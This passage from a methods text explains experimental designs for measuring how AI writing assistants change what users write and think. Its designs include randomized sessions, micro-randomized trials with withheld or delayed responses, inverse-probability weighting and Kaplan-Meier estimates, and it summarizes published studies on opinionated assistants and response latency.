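Three practical choices affect what the comparison means. The researcher should randomize who answers first by letter rather than by pause, because an employee who has listed their points once will remember them at the next pause. The outcome for all four groups should be the final letter, since only half the employees have locked answers. The researcher should also decide in advance whether the assistant may adapt to what employees have written. If everyone sees the same prepared argument about recruitment, the 9 points reflect only a change in the employees. If the assistant reads the locked answers, the 9 points also include the change in its responses, which is closer to how a real product with this feature would behave.

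The design needs a lot of people. With 500 employees in each group, the estimated effect of −15 points would have a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points. The 9-point difference between the two effects would have a margin of about 8 points, because it combines the sampling error of all four groups.

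## Withholding responses at random

Asking employees for a first answer changes how they think about their proposal. A researcher can avoid asking by withholding the assistant's responses at random and reading what employees write without them. The researcher can randomize whether an employee has the assistant for the whole proposal, or whether a single response appears when the employee pauses.

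Randomizing people shows what they write in a session without the assistant, while randomizing pauses shows what they write when one response is withheld after others have already appeared. In the invented figures given earlier, the assistant lowers the share of employees who mention staff cover by 25 percentage points when whole sessions are compared and by 15 when single responses are compared, so it matters which comparison a study reports. Neither design shows how employees would write if they had never had an assistant.

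### Randomizing people

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. They assigned 507 to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant that argued that social media is good, and 491 to write with one that argued it is bad. The assistant ran on GPT-3, which is now long out of date. Like the assistant in the four-day-week example, it made a suggestion whenever the writer paused for about 1.5 seconds.

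A separate group of 500 judges labelled the sentences. People who wrote alone argued that social media is bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The differences were smaller in the survey that followed, where 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant answered that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant moved survey answers by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

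The two assistants shifted people's views in opposite directions. If receiving any suggestions at all had caused the shifts, both should have moved views the same way. No group had a neutral assistant, so the study could not test this directly.

Copying explains only part of the result. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and about a quarter of participants accepted none. On a scale from −1 to 1, opinions shifted by 0.38 in posts written in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 in posts that took four to six minutes. This suggests that hurried writers were easier to sway, although the assistant may have affected how long people took.

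The people who wrote alone also show what the assisted writers would, on average, have written without the assistant. They tended to open with two positive statements, continue with two critical ones and reach a critical conclusion. Writers with the favourable assistant were more positive throughout. Those with the critical assistant were more negative from the first sentence on, but they too began more positively than they ended. The judges recorded only which side each sentence supported, so the study can't show which criticisms writers left out because of the assistant.

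Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. One group wrote alone, another had a GPT-3.5 assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, and a third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing alone.

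People who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The fixed list had a weaker effect, so something about receiving suggestions while writing seems to add to the influence of the arguments themselves. But the list also came earlier, arrived all at once and could not adapt to what the person had written. The preprint's abstract attributes part of the influence to people putting the AI's views into their own text. The design supports only the more cautious conclusion in the published abstract, that making the biased information easier to call to mind does not fully explain the effect (reprinted by Neuroscience News in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*).

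About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. People chose whether to accept its words, so this comparison is not fully randomized. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing probably started further from its position, which would make their shift look smaller than it was.

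The second experiment asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote. Its assistant, which ran on GPT-4, made suggestions on four topics, leaning liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms and conservative on voting rights for felons and fracking. People who wrote with the assistant moved towards its position, while those who wrote without it did not move. Participants have had time to forget an answer they gave weeks earlier, so they should feel less need to defend it than one they locked in a minute ago. Jakesch and colleagues had avoided asking in advance because they feared it would commit participants to their first answers.

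Some participants in the second experiment read a warning about the assistant's bias before writing, and others read an explanation of it afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. About three-quarters of the people with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Among the earlier participants, only 10% noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant shared their view, and 30% did when it opposed their view. Most also denied that it had affected their argument. This is a strong reason to use a comparison group instead of relying on users' own reports.

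The researchers deliberately gave these assistants a strong bias and measured opinions soon after a single task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary products. Measuring opinions can also miss cases where an assistant led a user to drop an objection, such as one about staff cover, without changing the user's opinion.

### Randomizing single moments

Health researchers who design phone notifications face a problem similar to that of a writing assistant's designer, who has to decide at each pause whether to interrupt. They developed the micro-randomized trial, which randomizes each participant many times instead of once. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) uses as its main example HeartSteps, a phone app that encouraged inactive adults to move more. In a 42-day trial with 37 people, the app could send an activity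 suggestion at five times a day, which each person chose in advance. Each time, it sent one with probability 0.6, unless its sensors indicated that the person was driving or already walking, or the person had switched suggestions off. The researchers then counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes.

To use this design for the letter, a researcher first defines which pauses are eligible, using only facts available before random assignment. A pause might be eligible if it lasts at least three seconds and the draft does not yet mention staff cover. Without the second condition, the study would include employees who had already raised the objection, so the assistant's response could no longer keep them from raising it.

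Users can also create the eligible moments themselves. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) tested kinds of feedback in a psychotherapy class. After each practice session, the system drew one of four conditions with equal probability. Students decided when to start a session, so some went through more draws than others and count for more in an average over all moments. An employee who pauses twenty times would likewise count ten times as much as one who pauses twice, unless the researcher averages within each employee first.

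At every eligible pause, the assistant generates its response before the draw. Generating it only when the draw requires one would take less compute, but the pauses with and without a response might then differ, because models sometimes produce nothing usable and some products filter what they show. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter that hides code suggestions a programmer would probably reject. On records from 535 programmers, it could have hidden about 25% of the suggestions, about 95% of which the programmers had rejected. Because a filter like this withholds responses when the user seems to have little use for them, rather than at random, the random draw should come after the filter and apply only to responses that pass it.

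The software then draws a random number to decide whether the response appears and logs the result and the probability it used. If the response does not appear, the software stores its text, and the time when it would have appeared, as a shadow response.

Shadow responses let the researcher measure the effect of an argument about recruitment by comparing pauses where the assistant showed such an argument with pauses where it had one ready but withheld it. Without the stored text, the comparison group would have to include every pause where the assistant stayed silent, even those where it was about to mention the phones. The researcher can also see when an employee goes on to write what the assistant would have suggested. If many employees come up with the recruitment argument themselves within a few minutes of the assistant withholding it, the assistant has been supplying thoughts that people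 were about to have anyway. This method works for only one pause at a time, because once the employee carries on without the response, the letter may take a different course, and a response written for the earlier draft no longer fits.

Finally, the researcher checks whether the employee raises staff cover in the next few minutes. The HeartSteps team chose 30 minutes because people might need more than 15 to act on a suggestion, while an hour's steps would include too much unrelated walking. For the letter, the window has to be long enough to catch objections that the response only delayed. But a twenty-minute window would include several later pauses, each with its own random draw, so the result would partly reflect what the assistant did at those later pauses.

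### The causal excursion effect

Statisticians call the quantity that a micro-randomized trial estimates the causal excursion effect. For pause number t, it is:

effect at pause t = E[ Y(earlier draws, 1) − Y(earlier draws, 0), given that pause t is eligible ]

E is the average over employees. Y(earlier draws, 1) equals 1 if the employee raises staff cover within the chosen window when the assistant has followed its usual random schedule up to pause t and then shows its response. Y(earlier draws, 0) is the same outcome when the assistant instead withholds its response at pause t. "Excursion" refers to this brief departure from the schedule at pause t. As with any randomized comparison, the average only bounds how many employees the response preempted.

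Withholding responses at random measures an average effect among people who have already had help. If the assistant shows 60% of its responses, an employee who reaches the tenth pause has seen between five and six responses on average. The chance of having seen none is 0.4⁹, or about 1 in 4,000. Even a very large trial therefore includes almost nobody who has worked alone for long, so it can't show how people would work in a whole session without the assistant.

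The effect also depends on how often the assistant speaks. Qian and colleagues compare a schedule that sends one message every other day with one that sends four a day. Under the heavier schedule, people may feel so burdened that they stop paying attention, and another message would then have almost no effect. Results from an assistant that shows 60% of its responses may not apply to a product that shows all of them. *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health* (Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues, 2016) therefore recommends that researchers always report how often participants received the treatment alongside its estimated effect.

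In HeartSteps, a suggestion raised the step count over the next half hour by about 14% on average, although the 95% confidence interval ran from about −1% to 31%. In a model that allowed the effect to change steadily over time, the estimated effect was 66% on the first day and 16% about halfway through. People may have grown tired of the suggestions, or the novelty of being in a study may have worn off. The trial can't separate these explanations because the longer people took part, the more suggestions they had received.

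### Weighting unequal draws

The probability of showing a response was the same throughout HeartSteps, but a designer may want an assistant to show responses more often at some moments. Suppose a study covers 500 eligible pauses early in a draft, when employees are looking for ideas, and 500 late in a draft, when they are polishing sentences. The assistant shows 80% of its responses at the early stage and 40% at the late stage. In this example, each pause is weighted by 1 divided by the probability of the action drawn for it, either showing or withholding the response.

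| Stage and result of the draw | Pauses | Objection raised | Probability of this result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, shown | 400 | 120 (30%) | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Early, withheld | 100 | 50 (50%) | 0.2 | 5 |
| Late, shown | 200 | 20 (10%) | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Late, withheld | 300 | 60 (20%) | 0.6 | 1.67 |

An analyst who ignores the stage of the draft finds that employees raised the objection at 140 of the 600 pauses with a response (23.3%) and at 110 of the 400 pauses without one (27.5%), a difference of −4.2 points. But showing the response lowered the rate by 20 points early in drafts and by 10 points late in drafts, so −4.2 can't be the average effect. Employees raise the objection more often early on, whatever the assistant does. Two-thirds of the pauses with a response came early, compared with a quarter of those without one, and this made the response look less harmful than it was.

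Weighting corrects the imbalance by making each pause represent all the pauses at its stage. The 100 early pauses without a response count five times each, and so stand in for all 500 early pauses. The weighted rates are:

with the response: (120 × 1.25 + 20 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 200 / 1,000 = 20%

without the response: (50 × 5 + 60 × 1.67) / 1,000 = 350 / 1,000 = 35%

The estimated effect is therefore 20 − 35 = −15 points, midway between the effects at the two stages, as it should be when each stage has the same number of pauses. Boruvka and colleagues prove that this calculation recovers the causal excursion effect when the draws are random and their probabilities are known. An ordinary regression that adjusts for stage would estimate −14 points because it gives more weight to the stage where the draw was closer to fifty-fifty.

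Weighting works only if the software logged the probabilities and the assistant could have either responded or stayed silent at every eligible pause. If the assistant always responded during the first paragraph, weighting could not show what employees would have written there without it. The estimate is also less certain when either outcome is rare. Even if all 1,000 pauses came from different employees, the estimate of −15 would have a margin of error of about 6 points, and the 100 early pauses without a response would account for more than half of the variance.

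### Carry-over and waiting for help

Even with correct weights, a user who is used to help may behave differently when the assistant is silent than a user writing alone. Carry-over is the effect of earlier responses on what a user does when the assistant withholds a later one. An employee who accepted an argument about recruitment at the third pause may still be developing it at the fourth, when the assistant is silent, and say nothing about the phones. The rate without the response will then be lower than in a letter written alone. Carry-over can also raise the rate. If the assistant argued earlier that people get as much done in four days, the employee may start to wonder about the fifth day while it is silent.

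Help can also affect how hard people try once it stops. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants worked on fraction problems, and one group had AI for the first 12. After losing it, this group solved 57% of problems on average and skipped 20%. People who had never had AI solved more and skipped fewer. The groups may have differed in ability, because the researchers excluded people who couldn't solve basic fraction problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by submitting its correct answers. A second experiment addressed this problem. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute once it was gone, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. This is weaker evidence of carry-over, since the people who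 asked may already have been worse at the puzzles.

Users who expect a suggestion may also stop and wait for it. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), 21 programmers used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code when the user stops typing, and then labeled recordings of their own sessions. On average, they spent 4.2% of their time waiting for a suggestion. After writing something to prompt a suggestion, they then waited for it about a quarter of the time. One explained a pause by writing "I was expecting the function skeleton to show up". Copilot was working normally in this study, and users might wait longer when an experiment withholds a response, since nothing on the screen indicates that it isn't coming.

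The 2023 paper on filtering suggestions includes waiting in its model of how long a piece of code takes to write:

time if shown = checking + P(accept) × editing + P(reject) × writing + waiting

time if withheld = writing

Here P(accept) and P(reject) are the probabilities that the programmer accepts or rejects the suggestion, and waiting time counts only if the programmer expects a suggestion and stops for it. Suppose that writing the code alone takes 40 seconds, checking a suggestion takes 5, editing an accepted one takes 10, and the programmer accepts half of all suggestions. If the programmer also waits 2 seconds for the suggestion, the code takes 5 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 + 2 = 32 seconds, so showing the suggestion saves 8 seconds.

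In this model, a programmer who gets no suggestion starts writing immediately. But one who expected a suggestion may wait for it first. If the wait lasts 6 seconds, writing the code takes 46 seconds when the experiment withholds the suggestion, and showing it appears to save 14 seconds. Six of those 14 seconds are time spent waiting, which someone who had never used the tool would not lose.

For the letter, waiting could bias the result in either direction. An employee who spends 20 seconds waiting for an argument to appear may not be thinking about the proposal at all. Another may use the silence to reread the draft and notice the problem with the phones, which they would have missed if they had kept writing. What employees write during a silence is therefore poor evidence of what they would think without an assistant.

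### Reducing carry-over and waiting

One remedy is to withhold responses for longer, such as a paragraph, a letter or a week. Employees then have time to stop waiting for a response and perhaps to move on from ideas they took from earlier ones. The researcher can also ignore the first few minutes of each silent period, when carry-over is probably strongest. Both methods leave less data. If 500 employees each write one letter and pause ten times, randomizing by letter instead of by pause reduces the number of draws from 5,000 to 500. Employees are also more likely to notice long silences, and they may open another chatbot or miss help they need.

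A trial can also measure participants before any of them get help. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the protocol for a year-long successor to HeartSteps, has participants wear an activity tracker for a week before they get the app. A similar week would show how employees write before they start using a new assistant, although many will have used others. This takes only a week, but the comparison is not randomized, so the effect of a busy month at work could be mistaken for an effect of the assistant.

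Researchers can also combine both kinds of randomization. Qian and colleagues describe BariFit, a programme for people who had had weight-loss surgery, which did this for 120 days. At the start, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to have occasional rest days from step goals or none, because they wanted to compare the two policies over the whole study. They also randomized, repeatedly throughout the study, whether to send particular messages. For the letter, researchers could randomly assign half the employees to have no assistant, then randomly show or withhold each response for the rest. In the group without the assistant, the software would still mark eligible pauses and measure the same few minutes after each.

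Suppose employees raise staff cover after 45% of pauses in the group with no assistant, and after 35% of silent pauses in the group that has one. The 10-point gap is only a rough measure of carry-over and waiting combined, because the assistant also affects when people pause and which pauses are still eligible. Another drawback of the design is that half the employees provide no information about single responses.

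The editor could deal with waiting more directly by displaying a notice that the assistant will be off for the next ten minutes. But some employees will treat the notice as a challenge and think harder than usual, and others will do something else until the assistant returns. To keep the comparison fair, employees whose assistant stays on should see a similar notice telling them so. A researcher could also randomize whether the silence is announced. Comparing announced and unannounced silences then shows how much the notice matters, but not how much of the difference comes from employees no longer waiting and how much from their extra effort. Neither kind of silence removes ideas that employees have already taken from the assistant.

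Existing data also allow a test for carry-over, because the draw at the previous pause was random too. Suppose that, at pauses where the assistant is silent, employees raise staff cover 33% of the time if it showed a response at the previous pause and 38% if it didn't. This suggests that one earlier response lowers the rate by 5 points, but the comparison is flawed because that response may have affected who reached another eligible pause. For example, an employee who raised staff cover straight after it would drop out of the comparison. Boruvka and colleagues define lagged effects that avoid this problem by following everyone from the earlier draw onward. For the letter, that means counting how many employees have raised staff cover by some later time, whether or not they paused again.

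The test doesn't require withholding any more responses, but a response's effects several pauses later are usually smaller and harder to detect than its immediate effects. Finding no effect would also be weak reassurance, because a single earlier response may have no measurable effect even if a month of responses has taught the employee to wait.

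## Delaying responses at random

A researcher can also delay a response at random instead of withholding it. When the employee stops typing and the assistant has an argument about recruitment ready, the software waits a random time before showing it. If the employee raises staff cover during the wait, the researcher learns the employee's own answer and how long it took. If the argument appears first, the researcher knows only that the employee hadn't raised staff cover by then.

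If the assistant responds before the user gives their own answer, that answer is censored, meaning that observation ends before the event of interest happens. This also occurs when a medical trial finishes while some patients are still alive. The employee may well raise staff cover a minute after the response, but by then the assistant's argument about recruitment could have suggested the idea or interfered with it.

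Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things take to happen, has standard methods for censored data. Random delays would let researchers apply these methods to assistants. The AI experiments described below all vary when or how help arrives, but none uses random delays to work out when users would have answered by themselves, so this section illustrates the method with invented numbers.

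### What ordinary logs leave out

Every assistant takes some time to respond, so an ordinary log already records, for thousands of pauses, whether the employee carried on or the assistant responded first, and when. An analyst might assume that employees who got a response before carrying on would otherwise have carried on at the same rate as those whose response had not yet arrived.

That assumption often fails because response times depend on what the user is doing. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) note in *Worth the Wait?* that difficult questions draw long answers, which take longer to generate. People presumably need longer for difficult questions too. Suppose 200 employees pause, half of them at an easy point in the letter and half at a hard one.

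| | Response arrives after | Would raise staff cover alone within 10 seconds | Would raise it alone within 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy pauses | 10 seconds | 30 | 90 |
| 100 hard pauses | 40 seconds | 10 | 30 |

Without the assistant, 120 of the 200 employees, or 60%, would raise staff cover within 40 seconds. The log shows 40 of them doing so in the first 10 seconds, so 80% have not. The assistant then responds to everyone still thinking at an easy pause. That leaves 90 employees at hard pauses, and 20 of them raise staff cover by 40 seconds, so 78% do not. The analyst multiplies 0.8 by 0.78, gets 62%, and concludes that only 38% of employees would have raised it. Knowing which pauses were easy doesn't let the analyst correct the estimate, because the log contains no easy pause that lasted more than 10 seconds without a response.

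Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that the problem is general. The paper considers animals exposed to several causes of death. Each cause has a time at which it would kill the animal if it were the only one, but a researcher sees only the earliest of these times and the cause it belongs to. With an assistant, the user's own answer and the assistant's response take the place of the causes of death. A model in which the times are independent can exactly reproduce any set of records, however large, and so can infinitely many models in which the times are related. If a model that assumes independence fits the log, the fit is therefore not evidence that the times are independent.

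These models can disagree widely about the answers that nobody saw. In one of Tsiatis's examples, with the time units read as seconds, the probability that the own answer takes longer than t seconds and the response takes longer than u seconds is:

exp(−0.1t − 0.2u − 0.02tu)

The last term links the two times, so that users who would be slow to answer tend to get early responses. This would happen if an assistant stepped in sooner when someone looked stuck. Setting u to 0 gives the share of users who would still have no answer of their own after t seconds if there were no assistant, which is exp(−0.1t), or 37% at 10 seconds. An analyst who assumes the two times are independent would calculate exp(−0.1t − 0.01t²), or 14%, and would believe that 86% of users would have answered within 10 seconds, when the true figure is 63%. The error in the previous example went the other way, so an analyst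 can't tell whether an estimate from a log is too high or too low.

*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which recorded characteristics of the users or the pauses overcome Tsiatis's result in two common types of model. The estimates then depend on the model correctly describing how each characteristic speeds up or slows down each event.

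In a post for Statistical Horizons, which runs statistics courses, Paul Allison explains that censoring usually doesn't bias results when the study's design determines when it happens. In other cases it may, and no test can rule this out. Allison simulated 10,000 cases in which either of two events could happen first and a hidden factor influenced the timing of both. The correlation between the two times was only 0.28, but a variable that had no effect on one of the events still appeared to make it significantly less likely.

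### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

When the software picks each delay at random, the study's design determines when censoring occurs. Employees given a 10-second delay differ only by chance from those given a 40-second delay, so the second group shows what the first would have done if the software had waited longer.

Suppose 300 employees work on a telephone helpline, where staff cover is an obvious worry, and each reaches one eligible pause. The software assigns a delay of 10 seconds to 100 of them, 20 seconds to another 100 and 40 seconds to the rest.

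| Seconds since the pause began | Employees still waiting at the start | Raise staff cover in this period | Share who do not | See the response at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 300 | 60 | 80% | 80 |
| 10–20 | 160 | 40 | 75% | 60 |
| 20–40 | 60 | 20 | 66.7% | 40 |

An employee who goes 40 seconds without raising staff cover has to get through all three periods without raising it. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, the standard tool for this kind of data, therefore multiplies the three shares:

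0.8 × 0.75 × 0.667 = 0.4

So 40% of employees would not have raised staff cover within 40 seconds, and 60% would have. If the delays come in many different lengths, the calculation has one step for each moment at which somebody answers:

share without an own answer at time t = product of (1 − d/n) over all such moments up to t

Here d is the number of employees who answer at that moment and n is the number who were still waiting just before it.

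A raw count would give 120 of 300, or 40%, but this share of employees who beat the assistant depends on the schedule of delays. If every delay had been 10 seconds, the raw share would have been 20%, even though the employees would have been thinking just as fast. An analyst comparing two assistants by raw shares might conclude that the quicker one made people think less, when it had only given them less time. Allison criticises a popular regression method on similar grounds. The method keeps people in the calculation after one event has ruled out the other, and in the simulation, a variable that affected only the timing of one event also appeared to affect the other.

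The estimate also shows how many of the interrupted employees would have raised staff cover by 40 seconds. The response interrupted 80 employees at 10 seconds. Their chance of getting through the next two periods without raising it is 0.75 × 0.667 = 0.5, so half of them, or 40, would have raised it. Of the 60 employees interrupted at 20 seconds, a third, or 20, would have done so. Adding these 40 and 20 to the 120 who raised it in the log gives 180 of 300, which is again 60%.

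Some interrupted employees will still raise staff cover after reading the argument about recruitment. To account for them, the researcher can count mentions in every group at the same moment. Suppose that by 40 seconds, 45 of the 100 employees with the shortest delay have raised staff cover, 20 of them before the argument appeared and 25 after. In the group with the longest delay, 60 have raised it. Showing the argument early lowered the number by 15. As with withheld responses, the comparison gives only a range for how many employees did not raise staff cover by then but would have with the longest delay, here from 15 to 40.

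The 40-second group alone could have supplied the estimate, since 60 of its 100 members raised staff cover. Using all three groups reduces the margin of error only from about 10 points to about 8. The stronger reason for mixing delays is that users wait an average of 23 seconds instead of 40, which users of a real product are more likely to tolerate. Everyone also still gets the response eventually.

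The estimate covers only the time up to the longest delay. An employee who has not raised staff cover by 40 seconds might do so at 41 seconds or never. Withholding responses is the better design for measuring whether the objection appears in the letter before the employee sends it. Random delays are more useful to a designer deciding how long an assistant should wait before responding.

The software also records typing, which comes later than thinking. An employee who thinks of the phones after 9 seconds and starts typing after 11 will count as interrupted if the response appears after 10. Using the first keystroke of the relevant sentence, rather than the last, as the time of the employee's own answer reduces this problem but does not remove it.

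### Whether waiting changes thinking

The calculation assumes that the length of an employee's delay is unrelated to how quickly they think, which the random draw ensures. The result shows what employees would have thought without the response only if waiting does not itself change what they think. Randomizing the length of the wait can't ensure this because all three groups wait.

The groups should behave alike while they are all waiting. In the example, about 20 employees in each group should mention staff cover in the first 10 seconds. If the numbers differ by more than chance would explain, something such as a progress bar has probably revealed how long the delay will be. But equal numbers don't show that waiting is harmless, since it might slow all three groups equally.

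Waiting could change the estimate a lot. Suppose one employee in five notices that a response is on its way, stops thinking about the letter and just watches the screen. The 60% who raised staff cover then all come from the other four-fifths. If the watchers would otherwise have raised it as often as their colleagues, the true share is 60%/0.8 = 75%. The estimate would instead be too high if people used the wait to reread a draft they would normally have left alone.

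*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of each response. Participants used GPT-4o for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a coworker who could not concentrate at home. The length of the wait had no detectable effect on how many requests they sent or how often they copied text.

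The length of the wait did affect what participants thought of the responses. On a seven-point scale, those who waited 2 seconds rated the responses' thoughtfulness at 5.76 on average, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for 20 seconds, although the same model wrote all the responses. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it to mean that the AI was thinking or processing. Others suspected a poor connection or an inefficient model, especially after the longest waits. These impressions need not bias the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which uses only what people do before the response appears. They could affect the comparison of total mentions at 40 seconds, because employees may take an argument less seriously if it arrives quickly.

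Only five participants, all with the 9-second delay, described using the time productively, for example to plan their next request. This is discouraging for a method that depends on people continuing to think while they wait. The true number may be higher, since Tan and colleagues asked how the delay had affected participants' use of the assistant and their view of its responses, not what they had thought about while waiting. These participants had also just asked for help, and a pulsing cursor showed that it was coming. An employee whose assistant offers arguments unasked may not know that one is coming and so has less reason to stop thinking, unless they have learned from past suggestions to wait for the next one. Random delays are therefore likely to work better for unrequested suggestions than for answers to questions.

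Research on brainstorming suggests that the randomness of the delays could itself change what users think. Groups that brainstorm aloud come up with fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately, and *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* identifies having to take turns as the major cause. *Production blocking and idea generation* (Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, 2003) investigated why in three experiments, in which individuals at computers faced delays like those of people waiting for their turn. Relatively long delays disrupted how they organised their ideas, and unpredictable delays made their thinking less flexible. An employee absorbed in the benefits of a four-day week needs some flexibility to get from recruitment to the phones, so an unpredictable delay might suppress the thought that the researcher is trying to measure.

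In those experiments, though, the delay came between having an idea and being able to express it. An employee with an open document can write the idea down at once while the assistant waits. The finding therefore applies most directly to software that locks the text while a response is pending, which is a good reason not to lock it. A researcher could also test for the effect by giving some employees a 40-second delay at every pause, so that they learn to expect it, and others a delay chosen at random each time from 10, 20 or 40 seconds. If those with the constant delay raise staff cover more often in the first 10 seconds, unpredictable delays may be inhibiting the thought, although employees who know they have 40 seconds may simply use the time differently.

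### Copying delays from other users

A researcher can also take each delay from another user's session, a method psychologists call yoking. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) used yoked delays in an experiment in which 398 participants wrote about the four-day working week. Each wrote at least 200 words with the help of four research summaries, two favourable and two critical.

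Su and colleagues randomly assigned writers to the first three of four groups. The first group wrote alone, and the second had a chatbot that would write text from the start. The third had a chatbot that gave only guidance until the draft contained a position and an argument for it, and would then write text. The fourth used the same chatbot as the third, but each writer was matched to a member of the third group and got the text-writing feature after the same number of minutes as that person had, regardless of how far their own draft had progressed.

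This separates the effect of waiting from the effect of having made an argument, because writers were at very different stages after the same number of minutes. Of the 94 people in the fourth group, 60 gained access to the feature before submitting their essays. Only 22 of these had written a position and an argument by then, and 16 hadn't written anything. A random-delay study needs this kind of variation, where the assistant sometimes becomes available before users have their own answer and sometimes after.

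The results also allow a rough check on whether the fourth group developed arguments more slowly than the third. If the two groups worked at the same speed, about half of the fourth group should have reached an argument before their copied time, because each person's time came from someone much like themselves. Besides the 22 who did so, another 12 had already submitted their essays when the feature was due and had presumably made an argument. Another 22 never gained access to the feature, 8 because the person whose time they copied had never earned it and 14 because a fault stopped the timer after 20 minutes. Depending on how many of these 22 reached an argument in time, the total was between 34 and 56 of the 94, or 36% to 60%. That range is consistent with equal speed, but also with a considerable slowdown.

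Even a clear difference between these two groups would be hard to interpret. Su and colleagues recruited the fourth group after the others, so it may have contained different kinds of people. Its members also saw a progress circle that replayed another writer's progress, so the circle could fill up while their own page was empty. Both groups could also ask the chatbot for guidance throughout, so what they wrote before the feature became available does not show how they would have written alone.

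The comparison between the second and third groups is fully randomized. On average, writers copied 47% of their essay word for word from the chatbot when it would write from the start, and 27% when they had to make an argument first. The third group also spent about five minutes longer writing, but found the chatbot no more disruptive than the second group did.

Their essays contained fewer counterclaims, which would include an objection about staff cover. The delay may have led people to think of fewer objections themselves, or it may have kept the chatbot's objections out of their essays. Su and colleagues counted counterclaims in the finished text, so we can't tell who thought of them. Some may have come from the critical summaries, so even the people who wrote alone may not have raised objections unprompted.

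### Longer delays

Delays of several minutes would give slower thinkers a chance to answer, but would also give people time to leave. Chen and colleagues studied waiting on compar:IA, a site run by the French government where visitors put the same question to two anonymous chatbots. They relied on responses taking longer when a model's provider is busy, which has little to do with who is asking. Across 324,029 conversations, doubling the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations, where waits were typically about a minute or more. In a set of 4.4 million replies from everyday use of ChatGPT, slower replies also made people less likely to continue.

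Busy periods can't fully replace random delays. Ordinary variation in how busy the providers were changed the wait on compar:IA by only about 10%, far less than the difference between 10 and 40 seconds. Responses also contained less reasoning text on busy days, so the content changed along with the timing.

These figures count people who stopped after a response had arrived, so they don't measure how many gave up during the wait. In a random-delay study, people who give up are also censored, but by their own choice rather than by the random draw. Suppose that 12 of the last 60 employees in the example close the document just after 20 seconds, and that 14 of the remaining 48 raise staff cover by 40 seconds. The Kaplan-Meier calculation assumes that the 12 would have raised it at the same rate as the other 48, and gives an estimate of about 58%. The correct figure is 54% if none of the 12 would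 have raised staff cover and 66% if all of them would have. The researcher should report that range, or keep the delays short enough that few people leave.

When the software draws a new delay at every pause, people who stop after a response create a different problem. Employees who got long delays early on are less likely to reach later pauses, and those who do are probably more patient. This selection doesn't affect the first pause in each letter, so that pause is the safest to analyse by itself.

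Delays that take up much of a task also reduce the time people have to use the assistant. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to imagine they were city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer over water it had contaminated. Participants read seven documents and wrote an essay justifying their decision in either 10 or 30 minutes. They could use a chatbot during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none. The essay score mainly counted valid arguments and references to the documents.

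| Access to the chatbot | Average score with 10 minutes | Average score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes scored higher if they began alone. None of the individual differences at 30 minutes was statistically significant, but the effect of access clearly depended on how much time people had. An assistant that delays its help may therefore benefit an employee who has the whole afternoon to write a letter and harm one who has to send it before a meeting.

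The study also gives a reason to treat a user's own answer as censored once the response has appeared. People who had 30 minutes and could use the chatbot only at the beginning worked without it for the last 20 minutes. Yet their essays contained only 0.28 more arguments that the chatbot hadn't given them than the essays of people who had the same kind of access but only 10 minutes. Among people who never had the chatbot, the extra time added 2.10 arguments. Thoughts that an early response interrupts don't necessarily return when the response is hidden, so a researcher can't hide it and resume timing the user's own answer.

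The 10-minute results may indicate that waiting for a chatbot affects people's work. People who had the chatbot only at the end worked alone for more than six minutes, but their final scores were lower than those of people who never had it (1.86 against 2.75). The difference was not statistically significant. They might have written less while waiting because they expected help, or they might have lost time to the chatbot in the last three minutes. Zhi and colleagues saved this group's essays at the moment the chatbot became available. Comparing them with what people without a chatbot had written by the same moment would distinguish between these explanations.

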